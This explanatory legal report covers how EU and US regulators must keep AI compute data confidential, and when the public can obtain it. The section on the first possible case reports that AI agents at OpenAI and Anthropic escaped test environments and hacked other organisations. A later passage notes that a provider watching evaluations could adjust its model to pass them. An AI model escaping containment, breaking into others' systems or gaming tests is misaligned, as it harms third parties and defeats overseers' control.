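# Confidentiality Duties and Public-Records Exemptions for Compute Data Held by Regulators

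## What compute data regulators hold and why companies want it kept secret

Compute data are records of the processing power used for artificial intelligence. They cover the number of calculations a company used to train a model, the chips it owns or rents, the buildings that house them, the electricity and water those buildings use, and the customers who rent the machines. Companies used to keep most of this to themselves, but authorities in the European Union and the United States now ask for more and more of it. The main collectors are the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models; the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Department of Commerce; and the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US energy statistics agency.

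Public-records laws give people a right to documents that the government holds, subject to listed exemptions, while confidentiality laws forbid officials to disclose what companies tell them. Which law prevails depends on the kind of record and the law under which the authority collected it.

Regulators ask about compute because they can count it before a company releases a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add that compute correlates with a model's capabilities and with the money invested in the model. They also say that third parties such as cloud providers could verify how much compute was used. But they concede that the link with capability has weakened as developers shift computation from the main training run to later stages.

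### Five kinds of record

The simplest record is the total amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model passes, or is due to pass, 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step. The law firm Steptoe points out that this duty can arise before training ends because companies plan their computing in advance, so the file may contain a company's plans as well as its past computing. The Act's Annex XI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers to include training time and energy consumption in the technical documentation they must keep.

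Inventories of chips and clusters describe what a company could do next. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) set out a plan to collect them, after a pilot survey earlier that year. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have reported every quarter on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. An Nvidia H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster at that threshold would hold about 100,000 of them. Erben and colleagues report that xAI's Memphis site was the first to reach that number, in July 2024.

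The EU already collects data on the energy and water use of data centres. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each year to a European database. They give the site's name, owner and municipality, its floor area, its installed power, its energy and water use, and the level of backup in its power and cooling systems. The European Commission publishes only national and EU-wide totals, on an online dashboard.

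The EIA proposed a comparable US survey on 27 November 2026. *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the survey would cover sites of one megawatt or more, collect about 1,400 responses a year and produce only aggregate statistics. The EIA had told two senators in April that it planned a mandatory survey, according to *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The November notice leaves unclear whether companies must respond.

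Export controls produce records about customers. In a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, BIS (2026) extended its controls to remote access, meaning the use of American chips over a network from another country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. A chip that performs 10^15 sixteen-bit operations per second scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 such chips. To apply this test, an exporter must find out who rents the machines,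 where the parent company is based and how much capacity the customer takes. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, so BIS should receive these applications over the winter.

Risk and incident reports are the category least directly about compute. Providers of the largest models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and those that follow the EU's code of practice also submit a safety and security report before they put a model on the market, as Steptoe describes. An incident report about stolen model weights, for instance, may have to describe the cluster that stored them.

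### What a rival can work out

A training total looks like a harmless large number. Its sensitivity comes from the arithmetic behind it, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) put in one line:

C = N × H × U × L

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, H the peak speed of one chip, U the utilisation (the share of that peak which the chips achieve in practice) and L the length of the run in seconds. Take a company that trains a model on 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so:

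20,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about six times the EU's notification threshold. The inputs are realistic for the chips of 2024 and 2025. Erben and colleagues put utilisation for language models between 20% and 60% and the usual training run at two to four months, and they report that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s.

A rival that learns the total compute, the chip count and the duration can calculate the utilisation, because the peak speed is in the manufacturer's datasheet. Dividing the total by the other three numbers gives 40%. Utilisation measures how well a company's engineers keep expensive machines busy, and it is hard to observe from outside. A competitor that reached only 30% would need 120 days for the same run on the same hardware, and would now know how much better it could do.

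The reported total reveals utilisation less precisely than the algebra suggests. The European Commission (2025) accepts any estimate that the provider judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. With that margin, the rival in the example can place utilisation only between 28% and 52%, which is not much better than the general range of 20% to 60%. But the Commission also expects providers to document their method, their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. A rival would learn far more from those working papers than from the total, so a secrecy rule that covered only the total would leave the more revealing information unprotected.

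The same total can also reveal how much data the model was trained on. For many large language models, compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) multiplied by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). If the model in the example has 400 billion parameters, the total implies about 26 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues believe developers tend to guard architecture and dataset size more closely than utilisation, which is one reason they recommend that regulators rely mainly on the hardware formula.

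### Three harms, not all of them legal grounds

Disclosing compute data can harm a company commercially, even when the data isn't about training runs. A supplier who knows how many chips a company needs can hold out for a higher price. A cloud provider with a competitor's customer list can approach those customers, and rivals who see a six-month construction plan can estimate roughly when the next large model might arrive.

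Disclosure could harm security by helping a saboteur or a foreign intelligence service learn where the largest clusters are, how much capacity each one has and how well it would withstand damage. Location is probably the least sensitive of these details, because a large data centre is hard to hide and the EU form asks only for the municipality. Redundancy is more useful to an attacker. The form requires operators to state whether power and cooling have one spare unit, a complete duplicate or some other level of backup, and a list of those answers would show which sites are easiest to disable.

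Companies can suffer reputational or political harm when neighbours, voters and legislators read the figures. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) describes a bill that would require the EIA to publish the ownership, energy use and water use of individual data centres, along with any supply costs that could end up on other customers' utility bills. Operators would also have to disclose whether the owners had signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials. Companies that fail to report properly could face fines of up to $1 million a day. A company may fear this publicity more than it fears its competitors, because local opposition can prevent it from getting a building permit.

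Public-records laws commonly recognise commercial and security harm as grounds for withholding records. Embarrassment alone is not normally enough, so a company that fears bad publicity has an incentive to describe it as a commercial loss. That description is sometimes accurate, because bad publicity can delay a permit and the delay costs money.

The EU treats every figure for an individual site in its energy database as commercially confidential, even the backup level, which a saboteur could use, and water consumption, which mostly interests people who share the water source. The Commission justifies this by saying that the underlying directive protects business secrets and provides for public access to the database only in aggregate. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced the confidentiality clause to lobbying by Microsoft and the trade association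 DigitalEurope, and legal experts told them that it may breach EU transparency rules.

### The legal vocabulary

A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, both of 2016, use versions of this definition. The utilisation figure in the worked example could well qualify if the company restricts who sees it, but the chip's peak speed does not, because anyone can look it up.

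Confidential business information is commercial information that a company keeps private, such as the price in an electricity contract or a delivery schedule, whether or not it would qualify as a trade secret. A company's labeling information confidential does not settle whether it qualifies. In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), BIS told commenters to mark the confidential passages, justify nondisclosure by citing a specific legal authority, and supply a second version without the confidential information.

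Lawyers also distinguish a duty not to disclose from a permission to refuse a request. A duty applies even when nobody has asked for the information, so an official who mentions a company's chip count over dinner has broken it. When a request arrives, a permission lets the authority refuse it but usually leaves the authority free to release the information, for instance because the figure is old. (Some exemptions are stricter and require the authority to refuse, often unless a public interest in release outweighs the harm.) A company protected only by a permission therefore depends on officials' willingness to use it, whereas a company protected by a duty can complain if officials disclose its information.

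Article 5(5) of the European Commission's data-centre regulation combines a confidentiality duty with a public-records exemption. It requires the Commission and the member states to keep each site's figures confidential, which governs how officials handle them day to day. It also classifies the figures as information affecting commercial interests under two EU access laws, one on the documents of EU institutions and one on environmental information. This classification is meant to give officials a ground for refusing requests for the figures.

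### The candour argument and its opposite

Companies and many officials defend secrecy by arguing that a regulator sees mostly what companies choose to show it, and that companies will report completely and frankly only if they trust the regulator to keep the figures safe. This argument applies most clearly where reporting is voluntary. When the EIA (2026) launched its pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia–DC area, it identified 196 companies, and any of them could decline to answer.

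The argument still applies when reporting is mandatory, because compute figures leave room for judgement. The European Commission's guidelines let a provider choose its own estimation method. The provider must count the computation spent on generating private synthetic training data, including discarded samples, but may leave out exploratory research that only taught its staff something. The guidelines also allow a 30% margin, so a provider could report a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP as 0.93 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, although doing this on purpose would violate the requirement to use its best judgement. On this view, a company that expects its answers to be published will have its lawyers draft them and will tell the regulator as little as the law allows.

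Opponents of secrecy reply that nobody outside the authority can check a secret figure. Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and parameter-based estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so a much larger gap in a company's return could indicate undercounting. Any competent engineer could make that comparison, but only with access to the figures. In Europe, researchers who study the footprint of data centres have only national summaries, according to the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*.

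The United States has no comprehensive official measurement of data-centre electricity use. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), an advocacy group's case for data-centre transparency, cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that data centres will use between 6.7% and 12% of US electricity by 2028. Part of that range reflects uncertainty about the future, but planners also have to rely on estimates of present use. Critics of secrecy also argue that companies have more reason to report accurate figures if they expect outside engineers to check them.

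## The secrecy duty in the EU AI Act

The company in the worked example used about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train its model. If it puts that model on the European market, it must notify the Commission, and Article 78 of the AI Act then requires officials to protect the company's trade secrets and other confidential business information. This duty protects the company against competitors and the public, but it doesn't let the company withhold anything from the Commission, which can demand the underlying records and fine a company that falsifies them.

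### How a training figure reaches the Commission

The regulator first receives the notice that Article 52 requires for models above 10^25 FLOP. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, the notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition for notification. The Act doesn't itemise that information, so a company could plausibly send its total compute and a short account of its method, and leave out the utilisation rate that its rivals would most like to see.

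Models above the compute threshold face stricter rules because the Act presumes that they pose systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. A provider that argues its model is an exception may end up sending the Commission more information. The Commission must reject arguments that lack substance, and a serious argument will probably reveal a good deal about the model's design and abilities.

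The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Competitors can normally infer from a listing that training used more than 10^25 FLOP, although the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute on other grounds. The list doesn't show whether the company used slightly more than the threshold or fifty times as much.

The technical documentation required by Article 53 and Annex XI is more revealing, but providers hand it over only when the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. Until then, the Commission has no copy that could be released in response to a public request or stolen.

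The Commission requests those papers under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It can cover the documentation and any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance, which for the example company might mean utilisation logs or the spreadsheet behind its estimate. The company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for anything they get wrong or leave out.

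Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Large companies that mislead a national authority about an AI system face a much lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

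This offence covers replies to requests, so a misleading Article 52 notice would have to count as a breach of the duty to notify. That is harder to prove because the Commission's guidelines leave providers room for judgement. An official who doubts a notice therefore has good reason to formally request the same information under Article 91.

Article 53(7) applies the confidentiality rules of Article 78 to everything that authorities obtain under Article 53, including trade secrets. Article 55(3) does the same for material about models with systemic risk, such as risk assessments and incident reports. Article 78 also applies by its own terms to any information that the Commission obtains in carrying out its tasks. It therefore matters little in practice that Articles 52 and 91, under which the notice and many of the most sensitive answers arrive, have no matching clause.

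### What Article 78 requires

Paragraph 1 binds the Commission, national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify AI products, and anyone else involved in applying the Act. A contractor that hosts the AI Office's files is therefore under the same duty as the official who reads them. They must all handle information in a way that protects five interests in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
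- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

A compute record can fall under several of these at once. Utilisation is a commercial matter, while the layout of a cluster's backup power is mainly a security matter. The Commission may also want to keep an otherwise harmless figure confidential for a while because releasing it would show a company where an investigation is heading.

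The duty covers information only when these interests are at stake, so a company can't make a fact confidential just by sending it to the Commission. A chip's published peak speed, for example, remains public when it appears in the Commission's file.

The Act protects trade secrets except in the cases listed in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive. These cover press freedom, the exposure of wrongdoing in the public interest, workers' disclosures to their representatives, and other legitimate interests recognised by law. Article 5 was designed as a defence for people sued by a company over a leaked secret, and it is unclear how it would apply to an AI Office official who releases a model's total training compute.

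Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must secure the data against cyberattack and delete it as soon as they no longer need it, though they may be able to justify keeping it for years. Under the procedural rules that the Commission adopted in July 2026, it has five years to fine a provider, and each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. An official could therefore reasonably argue that a 2026 training record is still necessary in 2033.

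Paragraph 3 requires consultation before authorities disclose certain information, but it gives compute data almost no protection. It covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with one another or with the Commission about high-risk systems used by police, border, immigration or asylum authorities. If disclosure would endanger security, the recipient must first consult the authority that supplied the information and the body that uses the system. The paragraph does not require authorities to consult a model developer before sharing its training compute total with one another.

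Under paragraph 4, the secrecy duty doesn't stop authorities from exchanging information and issuing warnings, or excuse people from providing information when national criminal law requires it. If the AI Office learned that thieves had copied a model's weights from a particular cluster, it could warn other authorities without first settling whether the cluster's location is a trade secret. It would have a much weaker case for including the chip count, because the recipients wouldn't need it.

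Article 78(5) allows the Commission and the member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and comply with the relevant international and trade agreements, and the foreign regulator must be party to an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Article 78 doesn't require anyone to tell a company that its information has been shared. A training compute figure that a company gave to the Commission could reach a US agency under such an arrangement, and American law would then help determine how well it was protected.

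Article 78 did not change in 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and amended many parts of the Act, but the five paragraphs of Article 78 in Osborne Clarke's text match the original wording. The Omnibus mainly affects other areas. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists delays for high-risk systems, new prohibitions on sexual imagery and simpler paperwork for smaller companies.

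The secrecy duty in Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025, the same day as the obligations of model providers. Article 113(b) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the Act itself, sets an earlier start date for several provisions, including Article 78. Companies that notified the Commission during the first year, before it could fine anyone, therefore had the same protection as those that notify it now. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, a page on the nonprofit's website about the Act, has caused some confusion because its banner gives the date 2 August 2026, when most of the Act, but not Article 78, began to apply.

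### What the EU treaty adds for officials and experts

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which long predates AI regulation, forbids EU staff and committee members to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, including in particular information about companies' business relations and cost components. The duty continues after they leave their jobs, which matters because a regulator's engineers may later work for the companies they supervised. It doesn't depend on the AI Act, so it would still protect a company's reply if a court later held that the Act didn't cover the conduct in question.

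The EU courts set out a test for this kind of secrecy in *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (2006). The information must be known only to a limited number of people, its disclosure must be liable to cause serious harm, and the interest at stake must objectively deserve protection. Under this test, the example company has a stronger claim to secrecy for its working papers than for its total, which reveals utilisation only roughly. A company that merely wanted to hide a missed notification would fail the last part of the test.

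A court can order the EU to pay damages for a breach of secrecy. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to compensate Stanley Adams for half his losses. Adams had reported the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche for anticompetitive conduct, and the Commission had handed over documents that allowed the company to identify him.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) extends Article 339 to the outside experts whom the Commission can appoint to evaluate models. Depending on the evaluation, the Commission can demand access to source code, model weights (the numerical values that a model learns in training) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. An expert with that access could learn more about a cluster than from any form.

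Under Article 3 of the regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, experts must declare their interests and promise to keep sensitive information confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. The Commission must assess their security arrangements before it appoints them, and the experts must keep those arrangements in place throughout their work. They must also follow the rules on strict necessity, cybersecurity and deletion in Article 78(2). If an expert fails to protect business secrets, the Commission may end the appointment. The regulation provides for no fine, so a company whose weights had leaked would have to seek compensation under other law.

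### Who may read the file in a fining case

The same regulation governs cases that may end in a fine. Once the Commission has sent a provider its preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the evidence. Under Article 8, the provider then receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets redacted. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the provider has hired and named in advance, can see the whole file without redactions.

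An accused company already knows its own secrets, so the main risk is that it will learn the secrets other companies have given the Commission. Suppose a cloud company writes to the Commission that the example company rented 30,000 chips instead of the 20,000 it declared. At the same utilisation and duration, the true total would be 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The letter might also contain the cloud company's prices and the names of its other customers. The accused company's staff would see a redacted copy, but its outside counsel could read the original.

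Those advisers can't be employees of the accused company, can't show the documents to anyone who hasn't signed the terms of disclosure, and can use them only in the case or in related proceedings. If an adviser takes a job with the accused company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, both the adviser and the accused company must tell the Commission, and the adviser must give assurances that the documents are no longer accessible. The Commission may require advisers to read some files on its own premises. In exceptional circumstances, it may withhold a document even from the advisers if the likely harm to the document's owner outweighs the document's importance to the defence.

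A cloud company has little say over whether the Commission opens the documents it submits. Article 91 is addressed to model providers, so a cloud company that reports on a customer will usually be doing so voluntarily. Under Article 9, anyone who volunteers documents agrees that the Commission may open them under Article 8. This is a problem for verification, because a cautious cloud provider might not report until the law requires it to.

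Article 9 sets out how a company claims secrecy in such a case:

1. The Commission may require the company to mark the passages it considers confidential and to name the people or companies whose secrets they are.
2. It may set a deadline for the company to justify each claim, supply a redacted version and describe each deletion in terms that reveal nothing.
3. If the company doesn't do this, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.
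4. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it tells the company that it will disclose the information unless the company objects within one week.
5. If the company objects, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision with a disclosure date at least one week after it notifies the company.

The last week gives the company a chance to ask the EU's General Court to suspend the decision.

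The redacted version needs care when the documents contain compute data. If the example company blacked out its utilisation but left the total, the chip count and the duration, any reader could calculate the missing number. The company would also have to remove a second figure or replace it with a range, such as "more than 10^25 FLOP" for the total. An official who checked each redaction on its own could easily miss the problem.

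### What industry won and lost

The Commission published a draft of these rules in March 2026. A month later, CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, argued in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that the draft exposed trade secrets to too many people and gave companies too little time to defend them. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describe the draft in enough detail to show what changed.

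| Issue | Draft, March 2026 | What CCIA Europe wanted | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unredacted access to the file | Named outside counsel and experts | Access only for those who need to know | Named outside counsel and experts |
| Time to object to disclosure | One week | Extensions for large or complex files | One week |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks, up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
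| Experts' security | Commission takes their protocols into account | Mandatory, verified protocols and deletion when the contract ends | Commission assesses protocols; experts maintain them and delete data they no longer need |
| Objections to an expert | No formal route | A right to object on grounds such as neutrality | Providers may submit reasoned observations |
| Logs of the Commission's access | Provider may have to disable and remove logging | No such power | Provider may have to disable logging |
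| Depth of access to models | Up to the level of the provider's employees | Programming interface first, anything deeper as a last resort | Whatever is appropriate to the evaluation, including employee-level access |

The association's most successful objection concerned the experts. It had complained that the draft disregarded Article 78(2), and the final text expressly applies that paragraph to them. The clause seems to be a late addition, because the regulation still lets the Commission dismiss an expert based on a provider's observations "pursuant to paragraph 4", although paragraph 4 is now the new clause and the observations are covered in paragraph 5.

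It did not win any change to the one-week deadline. The final regulation lets the Commission extend time limits that the Commission sets itself, but this one is set by the regulation, so that power probably doesn't apply. The deadline is less harsh than it sounds for a large developer, which by that stage may already have had to justify every redaction and can object by pointing to what it wrote before. A small company that supplied one document to somebody else's case could more easily miss the letter, and its failure to reply would allow disclosure.

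CCIA Europe objected to the logging clause because providers of the largest models have a legal duty to keep them secure, and logs help them do it. Logs also help protect confidentiality because they record who looked at what. A company that switches off logging for an evaluation will struggle to prove later that a leak came from the evaluators. But the Commission has a good reason for the clause, because a provider that can watch the tests can also adjust the model to pass them.

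### The first possible case

The Commission hasn't yet opened any proceedings under these rules. In October 2026 it sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents at both companies had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. A Commission spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 6 December 2026). Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings as early as December, though the decision could slip to January.

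Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that it is disputed whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that these were internal tests. The Commission would probably answer that a test which breaks into someone else's servers is no longer a laboratory test, or that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research.

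The replies probably describe test environments, network connections and security measures in some detail. For now, Article 78 and the treaty protect them, and nobody has a right of access to the file. If the Commission opens a case, the one-week procedure for secrecy claims will begin to apply, but the companies could dispute whether it covers these replies. Article 9 covers information that the Commission obtained "for the purposes of proceedings opened" under the regulation, and the replies arrived before that. The Commission would probably respond that the replies became part of the file when it opened the case, and Article 9 lets it demand redactions for any document in its file.

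### The complaint that secrecy blocks scrutiny

Civil-society critics worry about too much secrecy. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute's response, Uuk (2026) argued that the draft's confidentiality rules served providers and the parties to a case but did nothing to inform the public. The draft did not require publication of evaluation results, decision summaries or the status of proceedings. Without this information, Uuk argued, journalists, civil society and the European Parliament can't judge whether the Commission is doing its job.

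A broader version of this criticism holds that Article 78 lets companies obstruct scrutiny by calling everything a trade secret, but that tactic has little legal force against the Commission. Article 91 contains no exception for trade secrets, and Article 53(7) presupposes that authorities will receive them. A provider that withheld its chip count as confidential would be giving an incomplete answer, which is punishable under Article 101. If the documents didn't settle the matter, the Commission could evaluate the model directly.

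Companies have a better argument under Article 78(2), which is that a particular request goes beyond what is strictly necessary. CCIA Europe used the paragraph this way when it argued that the Commission should seek access to models only as a last resort. A dispute over necessity could delay an investigation. But the company would have to show that the Commission doesn't need the information, and a training log is plainly relevant to whether a company reported its training compute correctly.

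The criticism is much stronger where outsiders are concerned. A request under Article 91 is useful only if someone at the Commission suspects a problem, and secrecy keeps the data from most of the people who might notice one, including outside engineers who could cross-check a provider's compute total. The Act partly makes up for this with a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to a risk or ask the Commission to request information. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also file complaints, but they must describe the relevant facts, and they will rarely know how much compute their supplier used.

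They may also be afraid to complain, since the supplier could cut off their access or raise their prices. Uuk asked for an explicit rule keeping complainants' identities confidential by default. The final regulation has no such rule, so a complainant must rely on the general protection for confidential information and on the principle that Adams established in court.

Uuk had more success with conflicts of interest. The draft didn't require experts to declare their interests, but the final text does. Uuk also proposed that the Commission publish a summary of each evaluation, with trade secrets removed but enough detail to show what the evaluators examined and found. For compute data, such a summary could confirm that officials had checked a provider's total against its hardware records without revealing either figure. The Commission didn't adopt this proposal. Companies may have to mark the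 secret parts of the Commission's decisions, which suggests that it expects to publish some decisions, but the regulation doesn't require it to publish anything about an evaluation that ends without one.

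## Public requests for records held by EU authorities

Even if the Commission publishes nothing about a model evaluation, outsiders can request the documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law. It gives them a right to see documents the Commission holds, including companies' submissions and the AI Office's files. The secrecy duty in Article 78 of the AI Act probably doesn't remove that right by itself, because the judges in the Bank Austria case reasoned that professional secrecy doesn't extend to information the public has a right to see. Whether a request succeeds therefore depends mostly on the exceptions in the access law.

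### How a request works

Anyone who is an EU citizen, lives in the EU or has a registered office there can apply. This includes a journalist in Athens and the Irish subsidiary of an American AI developer. Applicants don't have to give reasons, so the Commission can't turn a company away for being a competitor. It also can't release a document to the journalist and withhold it from the competitor, because a release under this law is in effect a release to everyone. A successful requester can post the document online, which the outside advisers in a fining case can't do.

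Suppose the journalist asks for the notice in which the example company reported 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The Commission registers the request and has 15 working days to answer. It can take another 15 if the request is unusually large.
2. It consults the company, unless the answer is already clear. The company can object but has no veto.
3. It checks the notice against the exceptions and releases any part that none of them covers.
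4. If it refuses, the journalist has 15 working days to ask it to reconsider.
5. After a second refusal, or if the Commission misses its deadline, the journalist can sue in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

A complaint to the Ombudsman is free, but the Commission doesn't have to follow the outcome. In *Commission’s refusal to give public access to lithium mining project application* (2026), the European Ombudsman announced a finding of maladministration in a case that also concerned an application to the Commission. Neither the Ombudsman nor the EU courts appear to have ruled on a request for compute records from the AI Office.

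The right covers only existing documents that the Commission holds, which rules out technical documentation that the AI Office has never requested. In *Typke v Commission* (2017), the Court of Justice held that information in a database counts as an existing document if an institution can extract it with the database's ordinary search tools. The entry for a single site in the EU's data-centre database would probably meet that test.

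Two exceptions in Article 4(2) of the regulation matter most for compute data. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, including its intellectual property, or the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Requesters rarely establish such an interest through general appeals to transparency, because the courts expect them to explain why the public needs the particular document.

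The exception for public security, by contrast, is in Article 4(1), which has no public-interest override. If the Commission could show that a list of backup power levels would help saboteurs, it could withhold the list without weighing anyone's interest in reading it.

### What a company has to prove

In two judgments of 22 January 2020, the Court of Justice explained how much commercial harm a company must show. Both concerned the European Medicines Agency, which holds large amounts of company research. In *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA*, another drug company had asked for the clinical study report on Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. *MSD Animal Health Innovation and Intervet International v EMA* concerned toxicology studies of Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs. The agency decided to release the reports with some redactions, and the manufacturers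 sued.

They argued that reports of this kind were confidential as a whole, because a competitor could use them as a guide for its own application. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, who advised the Court, largely agreed, but the Court did not. It held that an agency may, but need not, presume that a class of documents is confidential, and that a company must explain how disclosure of the particular data would harm it. The harm has to be reasonably foreseeable, so a general warning that rivals might misuse the data isn't enough. The company must also explain this while the agency is still deciding, because a court will judge the decision on what the agency knew at the time.

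If the Commission followed the same approach with the training notice, the example company would not persuade it just by writing that competitors would benefit. The company could make a stronger case by showing that the figures in the notice together reveal its utilisation. The Commission could then release the total and black out the chip count and the length of the run.

The comparison with medicines has a weakness that favours AI companies. EU law bars competitors for several years from relying on another company's trial data to get a drug approved, which limits their use of a published report. No such rule stops an AI developer from learning from a rival's hardware records, so the example company could show foreseeable harm more easily than PTC could.

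PTC and MSD lost their cases, but the litigation delayed the releases. The President of the General Court suspended them in July 2016 while the cases were pending, and the final judgments came more than four years after the agency's 2015 decisions. An AI company that obtained a similar suspension could keep a training record from being released until the record had lost most of its commercial value.

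### Whether the AI Office can close whole files

For some kinds of file, the Commission can refuse access without examining each document, because the courts allow it to presume that disclosing anything in the file would cause harm. The requester must then show that a particular document falls outside the presumption or that an overriding public interest justifies its release. The Court of Justice accepted this presumption for state-aid investigations in *Commission v Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010) and later extended it to mergers and cartels.

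In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), a German energy company, EnBW, wanted the file on a cartel of electrical equipment makers so that it could claim damages. Competition law lets only certain people see such a file, and only on certain conditions. The Court held that those limits would mean little if anyone could get the same papers through a public request.

The Commission could make the same argument about AI cases. Its procedural rules bar even the accused provider's own staff from seeing the unredacted file, and it would be odd if a journalist could obtain more than those staff can. A court would probably accept a presumption against disclosing the file in a formal case against a provider, at least while the case is open.

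Companies must send routine notices whether or not they are suspected of wrongdoing, so a notice isn't part of an investigation and there is no special access regime to protect. The Commission could still rely on the exception for commercial interests, but it would probably have to read the document and justify each redaction.

The replies OpenAI and Anthropic sent in October fall between these two situations, because the Commission has asked questions without opening proceedings. In *Sweden v Commission* (2017), the Court accepted a presumption for the exchanges the Commission has with a member state before deciding whether to start a formal infringement case. The Commission could rely on that judgment by analogy. Even without a presumption, it could plausibly argue that publishing descriptions of the companies' test environments now would undermine its inquiry.

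The Court held in *Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht v Baumeister* (2018) that a regulator can't treat its entire file on a company as secret merely because it supervises that company. Baumeister had lost money in a pyramid scheme run by Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment firm, and asked Germany's financial supervisor for its records on the firm. The Court ruled that information in these records is confidential only if it isn't public and its disclosure would probably harm the company, a third party or the proper working of the supervisory system.

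Under the judgment, business secrets that are at least five years old are also presumed to have lost their protection, unless the company shows that they remain an essential part of its commercial position. Authorities can keep information secret for longer when they protect it for other reasons, as with information about their supervisory methods.

*Baumeister* interpreted a directive on financial markets, and the AI Act is worded differently. But the Court had already approved the same five-year rule for a cartel decision in *Evonik Degussa v Commission* (2017), which suggests that the rule applies beyond finance. The Commission may well still hold the example company's 2026 utilisation record in 2031, and if the rule applied to the AI Office, the company would then have to explain why that information still mattered.

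This rule suits training records better than records about buildings. By 2031, few developers will care how efficiently a competitor used chips that were ageing in 2026. But a data centre may run for decades, and a five-year-old description of its backup power could still help an attacker. To withhold it, the Commission would have to rely on the public security exception, which doesn't expire on the same schedule.

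### A clause that closes every site's figures

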